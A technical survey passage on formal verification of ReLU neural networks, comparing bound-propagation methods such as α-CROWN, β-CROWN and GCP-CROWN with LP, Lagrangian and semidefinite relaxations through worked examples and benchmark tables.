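These formulas describe the triangle only for z between l and u, which is why the supposition is needed. The LP optimum is now a minimum over the earlier variables of a maximum over α⁽ᴷ⁾. The expression inside is linear in the variables for fixed α⁽ᴷ⁾ and linear in α⁽ᴷ⁾ for fixed variables. Both range over closed, bounded, convex sets, so we can swap the minimum and maximum by von Neumann's minimax theorem. For fixed α⁽ᴷ⁾, the inner problem is a triangle LP with K − 1 hidden layers, and its objective is the row of coefficients that the backward pass produces. By induction, the best slopes in the earlier layers attain this LP's optimum, which completes the proof.

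The supposition holds when l and u come from backward passes with any slopes, from interval arithmetic or from the recursive LP, because none of these can produce an interval narrower than the triangles of the earlier layers imply. An exact solver can produce a narrower one, as in the earlier example, where z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 2, l₃ = −1 and the exact u₃ is 3. There the backward pass gave a₃ ≤ 3.1875 and the LP gives a₃ ≤ 3. The LP multiplies the upper line, a₃ ≤ 0.75(z₃ + 1), by four to get 4a₃ ≤ 3z₃ + 3, then subtracts three times the lower edge a₃ ≥ z₃, which leaves a₃ ≤ 3. No choice of slopes can close this gap, because a backward pass never uses the upper line and a lower edge at the same neuron.

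The proviso is also necessary for stable neurons, for the same reason. In the earlier example, where z₃ = a₁ + a₂ is always active, adding the constraint z₃ ≤ 5 lowers the LP maximum to 5, but the best slopes still give a bound of 5.25.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, which introduced the method now called α-CROWN, state that optimal slopes can match the LP when both use the same pre-activation bounds. They infer this from the duality framework of Salman and colleagues but do not prove it. They note that the two methods stop being equivalent, even with optimal slopes, when a verifier splits a ReLU into an active and an inactive case and so imposes l = 0 or u = 0. The supposition fails again here because nothing in the earlier layers forces z to have the prescribed sign.

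### Concave in the multipliers, not in the slopes

The LP's dual is a concave maximisation, so every local maximum is global. Lyu and colleagues state that choosing the bounding lines to maximise CROWN's bound is generally a non-convex problem for networks with more than one hidden layer (more than two layers in their count). Both statements are true because the two problems optimise different variables.

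With one hidden layer the signs of the coefficients are fixed, and J is a minimum over x of functions linear in α. It is therefore concave. With two hidden layers, slopes multiply each other. Let the small network feed a neuron z₃ = 2a₁ + a₂ − 0.75. CROWN's interval for it is [−0.25, 8], so it counts as unstable, and the lower bound on a₃ is

α₃·(J(α₁, α₂) − 0.75).

The best slopes are (1/2, 1, 1), which give a bound of 0.25. Gradient ascent started at (1, 1, 0), where the bound is 0, stops immediately. Raising α₃ lowers the bound, because J(1, 1) − 0.75 = −0.25, and changing α₁ or α₂ has no effect, because their coefficients contain the factor α₃ = 0. The bound is also not concave in the slopes, since its value halfway between these two points is 0, which is less than the average of their values, 0.125.

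In the multipliers the trap disappears. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the weights on a₁ ≥ z₁, a₂ ≥ z₂ and a₃ ≥ z₃, so that m₁ = 2α₃α₁, m₂ = α₃α₂ and m₃ = α₃. The bound is then

(m₁ + m₂)/2 − |m₁ − m₂| − 0.75m₃, with 0 ≤ m₁ ≤ 2m₃ and 0 ≤ m₂ ≤ m₃ ≤ 1,

which is concave. The starting point is (0, 0, 0), and the bound rises steadily along the straight line from there to (1, 1, 1). The whole of this line has α₁ = 1/2 and α₂ = 1, and an optimiser that works on the slopes has no reason to move to those values while α₃ is 0.

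Gradient ascent on the slopes therefore gives a valid bound at every step, but it is not guaranteed to reach the LP optimum. The result also depends on the starting point. In the example, CROWN's rule sets α₃ = 1, and small steps from (1, 1, 1) reach 0.25. But the rule sets α = 0 wherever |l| > u, and the slopes of earlier neurons that affect the objective only through such neurons start with zero gradient.

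A second, milder difficulty, which exists even in the concave case, is that gradient steps can overshoot the optimum. At (1, 1), the derivative of J(α₁, α₂) is −1 for α₁ and 1.5 for α₂, but α₂ is already at its upper limit, so only α₁ changes. Five steps of 0.1 times the gradient lower α₁ to 1/2 and raise the bound from 0.5 to 1. The optimum is at a kink, and one more step in the same direction gives α₁ = 0.4 and a bound of only 0.7. An optimiser should therefore shrink its steps and keep the best bound it has found.

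### Fastened CROWN

Lyu and colleagues were the first of these groups to turn the search into an algorithm, which they call FROWN. It gives up self-consistency. When FROWN computes l or u for a neuron, it can choose the lines in all earlier layers specifically for that neuron, so the same first-layer ReLU can have different slopes for different second-layer neurons.

Theorem 3 of the FROWN paper reduces the search to one number per line. With the slopes fixed, raising the intercept of a lower line or lowering that of an upper line never loosens the bound, even without self-consistency, so each line should touch the activation function. For an unstable ReLU, FROWN keeps the usual upper line and varies the slope of the lower line between 0 and 1. For sigmoid and tanh, it varies the point at which the line is tangent to the curve, wherever more than one tangent is possible. The bound is differentiable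 in these numbers, so FROWN optimises them by projected gradient descent, which clips each one back into its permitted range after every step.

If the search always found the optimum, FROWN on a ReLU network would give the same bounds as the recursive LP. The first layer's intervals are exact, so optimal slopes give the LP's intervals for the second layer, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the output. In practice, FROWN's bounds come close to the LP's. The table gives the average certified ℓ∞ radius and the time per image for ReLU networks, with both methods timed on a single CPU of the same type.

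| Data | Network | CROWN | FROWN | Recursive LP | FROWN time (s) | LP time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless Drive | 4 layers of 20 | 0.2019 | 0.2247 | 0.2269 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Sensorless Drive | 12 layers of 20 | 0.1996 | 0.2496 | 0.2740 | 4.39 | 9.46 |
| MNIST | 20 layers of 20 | 0.0183 | 0.0240 | 0.0245 | 43.31 | 199.40 |
| MNIST | 5 layers of 100 | 0.0261 | 0.0276 | 0.0278 | 10.42 | 446.07 |
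| MNIST | 7 layers of 100 | 0.0241 | 0.0258 | not finished | 44.94 | over 10,000 |

Across the ReLU networks for which Lyu and colleagues report ℓ∞ radii for both FROWN and the LP, FROWN obtains between 63% and 91% of the LP's gain over CROWN. On one MNIST network, FROWN's ℓ2 radius is larger than the LP's, 0.5710 against 0.5587. With exact solutions, the LP's radius would be at least as large as FROWN's, so the LP figure must contain solver error or sampling noise of the kind that Lyu and colleagues suspect elsewhere in their results.

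Optimising separate slopes for every neuron takes a lot of computation in wide networks. On CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, FROWN instead optimises lines shared by groups of neurons. For the ReLU networks, its ℓ∞ radii are 4.1%, 1.0% and 8.8% larger than CROWN's with four, six and eight layers, but in one case, the ℓ2 radius with six layers, its radius is 0.6% smaller. This may be because lines that help a group as a whole can loosen the bounds of some neurons in it.

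### α-CROWN and the intermediate bounds

α-CROWN also runs projected gradient ascent on the slopes of unstable ReLUs, but it differentiates through the whole computation at once. The intervals l and u of the later layers are themselves results of backward passes, so they depend on the slopes of the earlier layers. A gradient step on the final bound can therefore tighten the intervals as well, which lowers the upper lines that the next pass will use. The gradients come from standard automatic differentiation on a GPU.

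Xu and colleagues claim that optimising the slopes can give tighter bounds than the LP, and it does in the small network. For a₃ = max(0, a₁ − a₂), CROWN gave a₃ ≤ 2.25, and the LP built on CROWN's interval [−2.25, 2.25] gave 2.21875. With slopes of 0.875 in the first layer, the interval for z₃ shrinks to [−2.1875, 2.1875], the upper line becomes 0.5(z₃ + 2.1875), and the backward pass returns 2.1875, which is tighter than the LP's bound.

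The optimised bound can be tighter than the LP bound without violating any theorem, because the two methods no longer use the same l and u, and the LP's intervals are wider. The optimised bound is still a dual feasible solution of the triangle LP built on the new intervals, so that LP is at least as tight, and the recursive LP is at least as tight again. In the example all three equal 2.1875. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues on a trained network, the optimised bound soon became tighter than an LP built on the initial intervals, but a second LP, built on the optimised intervals, was slightly tighter than the optimised bound.

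A single LP can't make this improvement because the upper line contains products of variables when l and u are variables. The recursive LP avoids this by solving separate programs.

How close the joint search can get to the recursive LP depends on whether the passes share slopes. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, each unstable neuron has one α. If the passes share it, self-consistency holds and the result is the optimum of a single-line LP. For g = 2a₁ + a₂ − a₃, with the same a₃ as before, the final pass is tightest with slopes of 1 at both first-layer neurons, while the lower bound on z₃ is tightest with a slope of 0.875 at the first. The best shared slopes are (1, 1), which give a bound of 1.5 − 0.5 × 2.25 = 0.375. Separate slopes for the interval and the output give 1.5 − 0.5 × 2.1875 = 0.40625, the recursive LP's value.

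### α-CROWN against LP solvers

Xu and colleagues tested the method inside branch and bound, a procedure that repeatedly splits unstable ReLUs into their two cases and bounds each subproblem. Their baseline, BaBSR, bounds each subproblem by solving the triangle LP. The networks are three convolutional CIFAR-10 classifiers called Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244 ReLUs) and Deep. The table gives average seconds per property, with a limit of 3,600 seconds.

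| Bounding method | Base, easy properties | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP solver (BaBSR) | 522 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Fixed slopes, batches on a GPU | 587 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Optimised slopes, one split at a time | 94 | 737 | 287 |
| Optimised slopes, batches on a GPU | 12 | 375 | 82 |

In the second row, fast passes with fixed slopes were slower overall than the LP solver, even with hundreds running in parallel, because loose bounds force the search to keep splitting. The hardware alone therefore doesn't explain the gain.

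On the easy properties, which both methods always solved, BaBSR visited 585 subproblems and α-CROWN 2,589. Individually, the optimised bounds are thus weaker than the LP bounds, at least with the ten gradient steps that Xu and colleagues allow per subproblem. But α-CROWN took about 5 milliseconds per subproblem, while BaBSR took 0.9 seconds. BaBSR ran out of time on 50% of the Wide properties and 54% of the Deep ones, so its true averages there are higher than the table shows. The best LP-based verifier in the comparison, which uses a trained graph neural network to choose the splits, averaged 1,642 seconds on Wide and 1,846 on Deep.

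The procedure still uses an LP solver. Two splits can contradict each other, and a backward pass doesn't detect this, so Xu and colleagues run the solver on subproblems that the backward passes leave undecided.

α-CROWN became the basis of α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, every year from 2021 to 2025, as *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) notes. The same work shows that the choice of lines remains open for smooth activations. For ReLU, the lines αz contain an optimal choice, by the theorem above. For activations such as GELU the quality of the result depends on which family of lines the optimiser may search. With its own family, SLiR, it verified more GELU instances than α-CROWN, both before and after optimisation, though it took longer to set up the initial lines.

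### Lagrangian decomposition

Maximising the concave dual itself also avoids the non-concave search. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, by Alessandro De Palma, Rudy Bunel and colleagues, does this with one multiplier per hidden neuron.

The method cuts the network between each linear layer and the ReLU that follows it. Every pre-activation gets two copies, z_A as the output of the linear layer and z_B as the input of the ReLU, and a multiplier ρ of either sign penalises any difference between them. The bound q(ρ) is the minimum of f + Σ ρ(z_B − z_A). After the cut, the minimum separates into small problems:

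- The input and the first linear layer form one problem, the minimum of a linear function over the box.
- Each unstable neuron contributes the minimum of Âa + ρz over its triangle, where Â is the coefficient of a that results from the multipliers one layer later. This is the smallest of ρl, 0 and (ρ + Â)u, the values at the three corners.
- Each stable neuron contributes the minimum of a linear function over [l, u].

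In the small network with ρ = (−1, −1), the first problem is to minimise z₁ + z₂, and its optimal value is 1. The two neurons contribute min(0.5, 0, 3.5) = 0 and min(0.5, 0, 0) = 0, so the bound is 1, which equals the LP optimum.

Every ρ gives a valid bound, and q is concave because it is a sum of minima of linear functions. The maximum of q equals the optimum of the triangle LP with l ≤ z ≤ u at every neuron, including the stable ones. The decomposition can therefore give a tighter bound than optimising the slopes. For the maximum of a₃ with the exact limit u₃ = 3, setting every multiplier to 0 gives a₃ ≤ 3, while optimising the slopes gave no bound better than 3.1875.

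The dual of Dvijotham and colleagues has the same optimum but uses two multipliers per neuron, μ and λ. De Palma and colleagues prove that, for every λ, q(μ) is at least as high as that dual's value at (μ, λ). For example, μ = (−1, −1) and λ = (−3, −1) give −2.5 in the older dual, because λ₁ no longer cancels the output weight of 2 and a₁ moves to 3.5. The decomposition has no λ, and its bound q(μ) at the same μ is 1.

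### Starting from a backward pass

Both duals can start from any backward pass and reproduce its bound. The starting ρ is minus the pass's coefficients of the pre-activations, so ρ = −αÂ at an unstable neuron with Â ≥ 0 and ρ = −sÂ at one with Â < 0. When Â ≥ 0, the corner values are −αÂl, 0 and (1 − α)Âu. None is negative, so the neuron contributes 0, as in the pass. When Â < 0, the corners (l, 0) and (u, u) tie for the minimum at −sÂl, which is the intercept that the pass adds for an upper line. Stable neurons contribute 0 in both calculations. Hence q(ρ) equals the backward-pass bound. Dvijotham and colleagues' dual also needs the matching λ.

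De Palma and colleagues say in their proof that the corner (u, u) never has a negative value. This is false in the second case, but the result still holds because the two corners tie. For h = a₁ − a₂, both corners of the second neuron give −0.4375.

An optimiser that starts from CROWN's multipliers begins at CROWN's bound and can keep the best value it finds. De Palma and colleagues use two such optimisers. The first follows the supergradient, which generalises the gradient to concave functions with kinks and here equals the disagreement z_B − z_A. The second, a proximal method, adds a quadratic penalty on the disagreement, which makes the subproblems smoother and gives the step lengths in closed form.

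On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the supergradient and proximal solvers took about a thousand times as long as CROWN but gave much tighter bounds. The supergradient solver's bounds were consistently tighter than those from the same kind of optimiser applied to Dvijotham and colleagues' dual, and the proximal solver's were tighter still on average. Gurobi, a commercial LP solver, reached the exact optimum but took far longer, and stopping it early loosened its bounds without saving much time.

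Results inside the branch-and-bound verifier BaBSR follow the same pattern as those for α-CROWN. On the Base, Wide and Deep networks, verification took an average of 1,352, 1,237 and 783 seconds with Gurobi, and 809, 499 and 207 seconds with the proximal solver. With the better of two fixed-slope bounds, Wong and Kolter's and CROWN's, it took 2,418, 3,043 and 2,055 seconds and timed out on 66%, 84% and 53% of the properties. Gurobi ran on six CPU cores and the others on a GPU, so the times reflect hardware as well as algorithms.

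Xu and colleagues compared α-CROWN with an earlier version of the decomposition, using BaBSR's rule for choosing splits in both. α-CROWN took 375 seconds on Wide against the decomposition's 511, and 82 seconds on Deep against 230. The decomposition was marginally faster on the hard properties of Base, at 628 seconds against 634. Both approaches have the same optimum when the intervals are fixed. The decomposition's search is better behaved, but α-CROWN's steps take less computation and it can also tighten the intervals as it optimises.

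### General LP solvers on GPUs

LP solvers that run on GPUs have since changed the comparison with Gurobi. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) surveys solvers built on the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which alternates small steps on the variables and on the multipliers. Each iteration mainly multiplies by the constraint matrix and its transpose. For the triangle LP, that matrix consists largely of the network's weights, so an iteration takes roughly as much computation as a forward and a backward pass, if the solver exploits convolutions instead of writing them out as large sparse matrices.

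The main difference is that GPU LP solvers speed up one large LP, while bound propagation handles many small bounding problems at once. *GEAR* (2026) draws this contrast and applies bound propagation to the global optimisation of nonlinear programs. For one output bound on a very large network, a GPU solver may well be competitive with slope optimisation, and it has the convergence guarantee of a convex problem. The recursive LP and branch and bound need thousands of related programs, which suits the batched methods better. De Palma and colleagues run up to 45,000 bounding computations at a time.

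A first-order solver's approximate multipliers also give slopes. If the solver puts weight τ on a ≥ z and weight m on a ≥ 0 at a neuron, that neuron's slope is α = τ/(τ + m). One backward pass with these slopes gives a valid bound, apart from rounding. This bound equals the LP optimum when the multipliers are optimal and no neuron has weight on both the upper and lower constraints of its triangle.

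*H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) presents a GPU solver whose iterations can also produce certificates that an LP has no solution. Branch and bound needs these certificates for contradictory splits, the case in which α-CROWN falls back on an LP solver. β-CROWN instead added multipliers for the split constraints to the backward pass.

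## 2021–2026: Split constraints, cuts and other relaxations

The bound from optimal slopes equals the optimum of the triangle LP for a fixed set of constraints, but later verifiers add more. Branch and bound constrains the sign of z at every neuron it splits, and cutting planes add inequalities that link several neurons. A backward pass that optimizes only its slopes has no multipliers for these new constraints, so its best bound can be looser than the optimum of the enlarged LP. The pass needs one more multiplier for each added constraint to restore the equality.

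### What a split loses without a multiplier

Branch and bound proves a property once every subproblem has a positive bound. Suppose a verifier splits neuron 1 of the small network into the cases z₁ ≥ 0 and z₁ ≤ 0. In the subproblem z₁ ≥ 0, the ReLU is active, so a₁ = z₁ and f = 2z₁ + a₂. The LP minimum is 1, because

2z₁ + a₂ ≥ z₁ + (z₁ + z₂) ≥ 0 + 2x₂ + 3 ≥ 1

and x = (−0.5, −1) attains it. A pass that merely marks neuron 1 as active can still vary α₂, and gets

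2z₁ + α₂z₂ = (2 − α₂)x₁ + (2 + α₂)(x₂ + 1.5) − 1.5α₂ + 1.5α₂ ≥ 1.5α₂ − 1,

which is 0.5 at best. At α₂ = 1 the minimiser is x = (−1, −1), where z₁ = −0.5, a point that the split has excluded.

Since z₁ ≥ 0 in this subproblem, subtracting βz₁ for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the objective. With β = 1, the objective becomes 2z₁ + z₂ − z₁ = z₁ + z₂, and the pass gives it a lower bound of 1, which is the LP optimum.

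In the subproblem z₁ ≤ 0, a₁ is 0 and f = a₂. Slopes alone give α₂z₂ ≥ −0.5α₂, so the best bound is 0. Adding βz₁ with β = 1 again gives z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1. Without multipliers, the worst-case bound after the split would therefore be 0, lower than the bound of 1 that optimal slopes gave before the split. That earlier bound used α₁ = 1/2, which put a weight of 1 on a₁ ≥ 0. The split fixes the slope and removes this weight. In the subproblem where a₁ = z₁, the constraint a₁ ≥ 0 is the same as z₁ ≥ 0, and β restores the weight.

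### β-CROWN

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, made this correction part of the backward pass. At each layer the step from post-activation to pre-activation coefficients becomes

A⁽ᵏ⁾ = Â⁽ᵏ⁾D⁽ᵏ⁾ + β⁽ᵏ⁾ᵀS⁽ᵏ⁾.

S is a diagonal matrix with −1 for a neuron split to z ≥ 0, +1 for one split to z ≤ 0, and 0 elsewhere. D has the entry 1 for a neuron split to z ≥ 0 and 0 for one split to z ≤ 0, as if the neuron were stable. The pass then continues as before. In Wong and Kolter's notation, a neuron split to z ≥ 0 has ν = ν̂ + β instead of ν̂, and one split to z ≤ 0 has ν = −β instead of 0.

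Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound by weak duality, and β = 0 gives CROWN's bound. Wang and colleagues derive the rule in two ways: by adding the split constraints to the objective during the backward pass, and from the dual of the LP. They show that, with l and u fixed, the maximum over all α in [0, 1] and all β ≥ 0 equals the optimum of the triangle LP with the split constraints.

The induction from the previous section extends to this case. At each layer it now takes one further step, which moves that layer's split constraints into the objective by LP duality. It also keeps its earlier condition, that the recorded l and u of the unsplit neurons must not be tighter than the rest of the LP implies. Where they are tighter, they need multipliers too. In the example with z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 2 and the exact limit u₃ = 3, no slopes could improve on a₃ ≤ 3.1875. A multiplier of 0.75 on z₃ ≤ 3 gives

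a₃ ≤ 0.75(z₃ + 1) ≤ 0.75 × 4 = 3,

which is the LP's value.

The multipliers also detect contradictory splits. If z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, then f = 0 and the pass returns the minimum of β₁z₁ + β₂z₂. With β₁ = β₂ = β, this sum is β(2x₂ + 3) ≥ β, so the minimum grows without limit as β increases, and no input satisfies both splits. Any positive bound is enough to close the subproblem. Unlike α-CROWN, β-CROWN needs no LP solver to detect such contradictions, and Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete.

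The fixed-bounds condition matters because β-CROWN also recomputes l and u, using separate slopes and multipliers for the intermediate passes. In the subproblem z₁ ≤ 0, a pass for z₂ with β = 1 raises the lower bound on z₂ from −0.5 to 1, so neuron 2 becomes stable. As with α-CROWN, these updates can make the final bound tighter than that of an LP built on the old intervals. Giving every neuron its own set of variables would require on the order of L²d² variables for L layers of d neurons, so Wang and colleagues share each set among the neurons of a layer.

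On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, CROWN or DeepPoly alone verified 16.0% of 1,000 images, and β-CROWN with branch and bound verified 69.9%. PRIMA, which relaxes several neurons jointly, verified 51.0%, and an attack set an upper limit of 84.2%. Part of the gain on this network comes from intermediate bounds that an integer programming solver had tightened. On a larger adversarially trained MNIST network, β-CROWN verified 70.5% of 200 images in about 21 seconds each, while a semidefinite verifier took more than 20 hours per image and verified 43.4%. The convex relaxation barrier still limits the bound on each subproblem, but splitting into more subproblems can take the overall bound past it.

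### General cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that every real run of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. In the small network, a₁ + a₂ is convex in x and its largest corner value is 5, so a₁ + a₂ ≤ 5 is a valid cut. The triangle LP allows 5.25. Using the cut once gives

f = 2a₁ + a₂ ≤ a₁ + 5 ≤ 3.5 + 5 = 8.5,

the true maximum, where the triangle LP gave 8.75.

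Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, introduced GCP-CROWN, which extends the backward pass to any linear cut over neurons in any layers. For a lower bound, a cut with multiplier β changes the pass in up to three places. β times its coefficients on post-activations is added to Â before the ReLU step, β times its coefficients on pre-activations is added to A after that step, and β times its right-hand side is subtracted from the constant. β-CROWN is the special case in which each cut involves a single pre-activation.

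Cuts may also contain the variables t of the integer formulation, which are 0 for an active neuron and 1 for an inactive one. The triangle relaxation eliminates t, so the pass has to go back to the two constraints a ≤ u(1 − t) and a ≤ z − lt. The ordinary upper line is their weighted average, with weights −l/(u − l) and s chosen so that t cancels. When a cut adds its own term in t, these weights have to change.

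Let v = a₁ + a₂ − 2x₂, where an always-active neuron can carry x₂ forward. The upper lines give v ≤ 3.5 − 0.25x₂ ≤ 3.75. Since z₁ + z₂ is at least 1, the two neurons are never both inactive, so t₁ + t₂ ≤ 1 is a valid cut. Taking a ≤ z + 0.5t with weight 1 at each neuron and the cut with weight 0.5 gives

a₁ + a₂ ≤ z₁ + z₂ + 0.5(t₁ + t₂) ≤ 2x₂ + 3.5.

Hence v ≤ 3.5, which is exact at x = (1, −1).

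In general, if the coefficient of a is −w and the cuts put weight κ on t, the constraint a ≤ z − lt needs the weight (wu + κ)/(u − l), clipped to between 0 and w. Here that is (3.5 + 0.5)/4 = 1. Zhang and colleagues use the opposite indicator, 1 for active, so the cut term in their formula should have a minus sign. Their theorem has a plus sign, which is inconsistent with its own case limits. In this example, the plus sign would give the weight 0.75 and an upper bound on v no higher than 3.25, although v reaches 3.5.

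With the sign corrected, every α in [0, 1] and β ≥ 0 gives a dual feasible solution of the triangle LP with the cuts added. Zhang and colleagues claim only a lower bound on that LP's optimum, and even the best α and β can give a bound below it. For example, when minimizing a₁ + z₁ with the cut t₁ ≤ 0, the LP gives 0, because a₁ ≤ z₁ and a₁ ≥ 0 force z₁ ≥ 0. In the pass, a₁ has a positive coefficient, so neither constraint that contains t gets any weight. The cut therefore cannot improve the bound, and the best result is −0.5. If the cut is written as z₁ ≥ 0 instead, a multiplier of 1 gives 0.

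A dual solution with cuts proves a bound for the network only if the cuts are valid, so a full certificate must also prove each cut. Zhang and colleagues take their cuts from cplex, a commercial integer programming solver. They run it on the CPU with its own branching switched off, while bound propagation runs on a GPU. Cplex derives the cuts for the unsplit problem, so they stay valid in every subproblem. The oval21 benchmark has 30 hard CIFAR-10 properties from the 2021 verification competition, and an attack had found counterexamples to three of them. GCP-CROWN verified 23, compared with 11 for the best competition entries.

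### Relaxing the weighted sum together with the ReLU

The triangle relaxation bounds a using only the single number z, so in the small network its upper line has the same value at x = (1, 1) and x = (−1, −1), where z₂ = 1.5. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues instead relax a = max(0, w·v + b) as a function of all the neuron's inputs v, each within a known interval, and describe the convex hull of its graph exactly.

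The lower constraints are still a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, but there are many upper ones. Let lowᵢ and highᵢ be the ends of input i's interval at which wᵢvᵢ is smallest and largest. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their low ends and the rest are at their high ends. For every I and every further input h with ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and ℓ(I ∪ {h}) < 0, the hull has the inequality

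a ≤ Σ wᵢ(vᵢ − lowᵢ) + ℓ(I)·(v_h − low_h)/(high_h − low_h),

where the sum runs over I. For neuron 2 of the small network, the low ends are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, ℓ of either single input is 1.5, and ℓ of both is −0.5. That leaves two inequalities:

a₂ ≤ 1.75 − x₁ + 0.75x₂

a₂ ≤ 1.75 − 0.75x₁ + x₂

Their average is exactly the triangle's upper line. At (1, 1) the first gives 1.5, the true value, and the line gives 1.75.

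The number of such inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but finding the one that a given point violates most takes only linear time. The fast algorithm, FastC2V, uses this in a loop. It runs a backward pass with DeepPoly's or Fast-Lin's lines, then a forward pass to reconstruct the point that attains the bound. At each neuron where that point violates a hull inequality, it replaces the upper line with the most violated one and repeats the pass. For the maximum of f, the first pass gives 8.75 at x = (1, 1) with a₂ = 1.75. This violates the first inequality, and the second pass gives

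f ≤ 1.75(x₁ + x₂ + 2) + 1.75 − x₁ + 0.75x₂ = 0.75x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 5.25 ≤ 8.5.

The multipliers of this pass, 2 on the upper line of a₁ and 1 on the new inequality for a₂, form a dual feasible solution of the LP that contains each neuron's full hull. No dual feasible solution of the triangle LP can prove the bound of 8.5, because that LP has a feasible point with value 8.75. The pass still keeps only one lower and one upper constraint per neuron, so its bound is generally looser than the hull LP's optimum.

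FastC2V verified more images than the recursive triangle LP on six of seven networks, each tested on up to 1,000 images. On the MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, FastC2V verified 392 images at 57 seconds each, the LP verified 307 at 2,825 seconds each, and DeepPoly verified 259. OptC2V, which adds the same inequalities to an LP solver, verified 528 but took longer than the plain LP. These results suggest that one well-chosen upper inequality per neuron usually helped more than the triangle's second lower edge.

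### Sparse dual solvers

The dual of the hull LP has one multiplier for every inequality, far too many to store, but a dual feasible solution can leave almost all of them at zero. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues used this in an active-set solver, which keeps multipliers for a small set of inequalities and enlarges the set as it runs. For the maximum of f, the solver would start from the triangle's multipliers, which give an upper bound of 8.75, and would reach 8.5 after adding one inequality.

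The following table gives the average seconds per property for several bounding methods inside branch and bound. Each average covers 100 properties on the Base, Wide or Deep network, with timeouts counted as 3,600 seconds. FSB is a split rule that uses quick bounds to choose among a few of BaBSR's best candidates.

| Bounding method | Split rule | Base | Branches on Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
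| α-CROWN | BaBSR | 695 | 119,523 | 496 | 106 |
| Active-set dual | BaBSR | 382 | 12,005 | 166 | 190 |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 | 509,609 | 118 | 6.1 |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 | 208,018 | 78 | 5.7 |
| GCP-CROWN | FSB | 4.1 | 2,581 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

The active-set solver needed about 42 times fewer branches than β-CROWN on Base with the same split rule, but took longer. Wang and colleagues conclude that in most settings its extra computation offsets the benefit of its tighter relaxation. The times come from different papers and machines, so small differences mean little. GCP-CROWN had no timeouts on the 300 properties, while β-CROWN with FSB timed out on 3% of those for Base and 2% of those for Wide. GCP-CROWN uses cuts that the integer solver has already generated, and its pass needs little more work than β-CROWN's.

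### An offset from a semidefinite dual

*SDP-CROWN* avoids the box that loosens bound propagation on an ℓ2 ball. It keeps a linear bound on a whole layer but computes its constant from the ball itself. Suppose the pre-activations z lie within ρ of a centre m. For any slopes g and any λ > 0, the theorem states that

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − ½[λ(ρ² − ‖m‖²) + Σφᵢ²/λ],

where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λmᵢ, gᵢ + λmᵢ, 0).

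*SDP-CROWN* derives the constant from the dual of a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which certain matrices of variables must have no negative eigenvalues. The same formula follows from weak duality with a single multiplier λ ≥ 0. Adding (λ/2)(‖z − m‖² − ρ²) to c·ReLU(z) − g·z never raises its value inside the ball. The result splits into one term per neuron, each made of one quadratic for zᵢ ≥ 0 and another for zᵢ ≤ 0. Minimising these terms gives the φᵢ.

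Let x in the small network range over the disc of radius √2 that passes through the corners of the square. Then z ranges over the disc of radius 2 around (1.5, 1.5), and l, u and the upper lines do not change. The backward pass gives

f ≤ 0.875x₁ + 2.625x₂ + 5.25 ≤ 9.163.

This is also the best bound that the triangle constraints allow on the disc. The semidefinite bound with g = 0 and λ = √5/2 gives f ≤ 4.5 + 2√5 = 8.972, the true maximum. If g instead takes the slopes of the upper lines, the best λ gives only 9.491, which is worse than the backward pass. The new constant is guaranteed to be at least as good for the same slopes when the ball is centred at zero, but this disc is not. A verifier should therefore optimise the slopes together with λ, which *SDP-CROWN* allows, or keep the better of the two constants.

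For one layer, the *SDP-CROWN* bound comes from a dual feasible solution of the semidefinite relaxation rather than the triangle LP. The method adds one parameter λ per layer, whereas a full semidefinite verifier couples all pairs of neurons in a layer and needs roughly cubic time. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and ℓ2 perturbations, *SDP-CROWN* verified 63.5% of the images at 73 seconds each, compared with 2.5% for α-CROWN and 5.0% for β-CROWN. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, which limit how much each layer can stretch a distance, verified 47.5%.

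### Constraints on the input, and work from 2026

A split in the first layer is a linear constraint on the input, so a verifier can also apply it at the end of the pass. For z₁ ≥ 0, the pass without a multiplier ends with x₁ + 3x₂ + 4.5, and the constraint is x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1.5. With multiplier β, the bound is

4.5 − 1.5β − |1 − β| − |3 − β|.

This function is concave, and its slope changes only at β = 1 and β = 3. Checking those points gives the maximum, 1, without gradient steps. *Fit-LRP* (2026) describes how Clip-and-Verify, an extension of α,β-CROWN, uses such a dual to tighten intermediate bounds, which reduces the number of subproblems by up to 96%. The solution is exact for one constraint. For several constraints, Clip-and-Verify optimises the multipliers one after another, which is faster than optimising them jointly but can give a looser bound.

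A method that changes one split multiplier at a time can miss a contradiction between splits. For example, the contradictory splits z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 have the dual bound ½(β₁ + β₂) − |β₁ − β₂|, where β₁ and β₂ are their multipliers. Raising both multipliers equally from zero raises the bound without limit, but raising either one alone lowers it, so a method that starts from zero never finds the contradiction. *Fit-LRP* computes the final bound exactly under several constraints at once.

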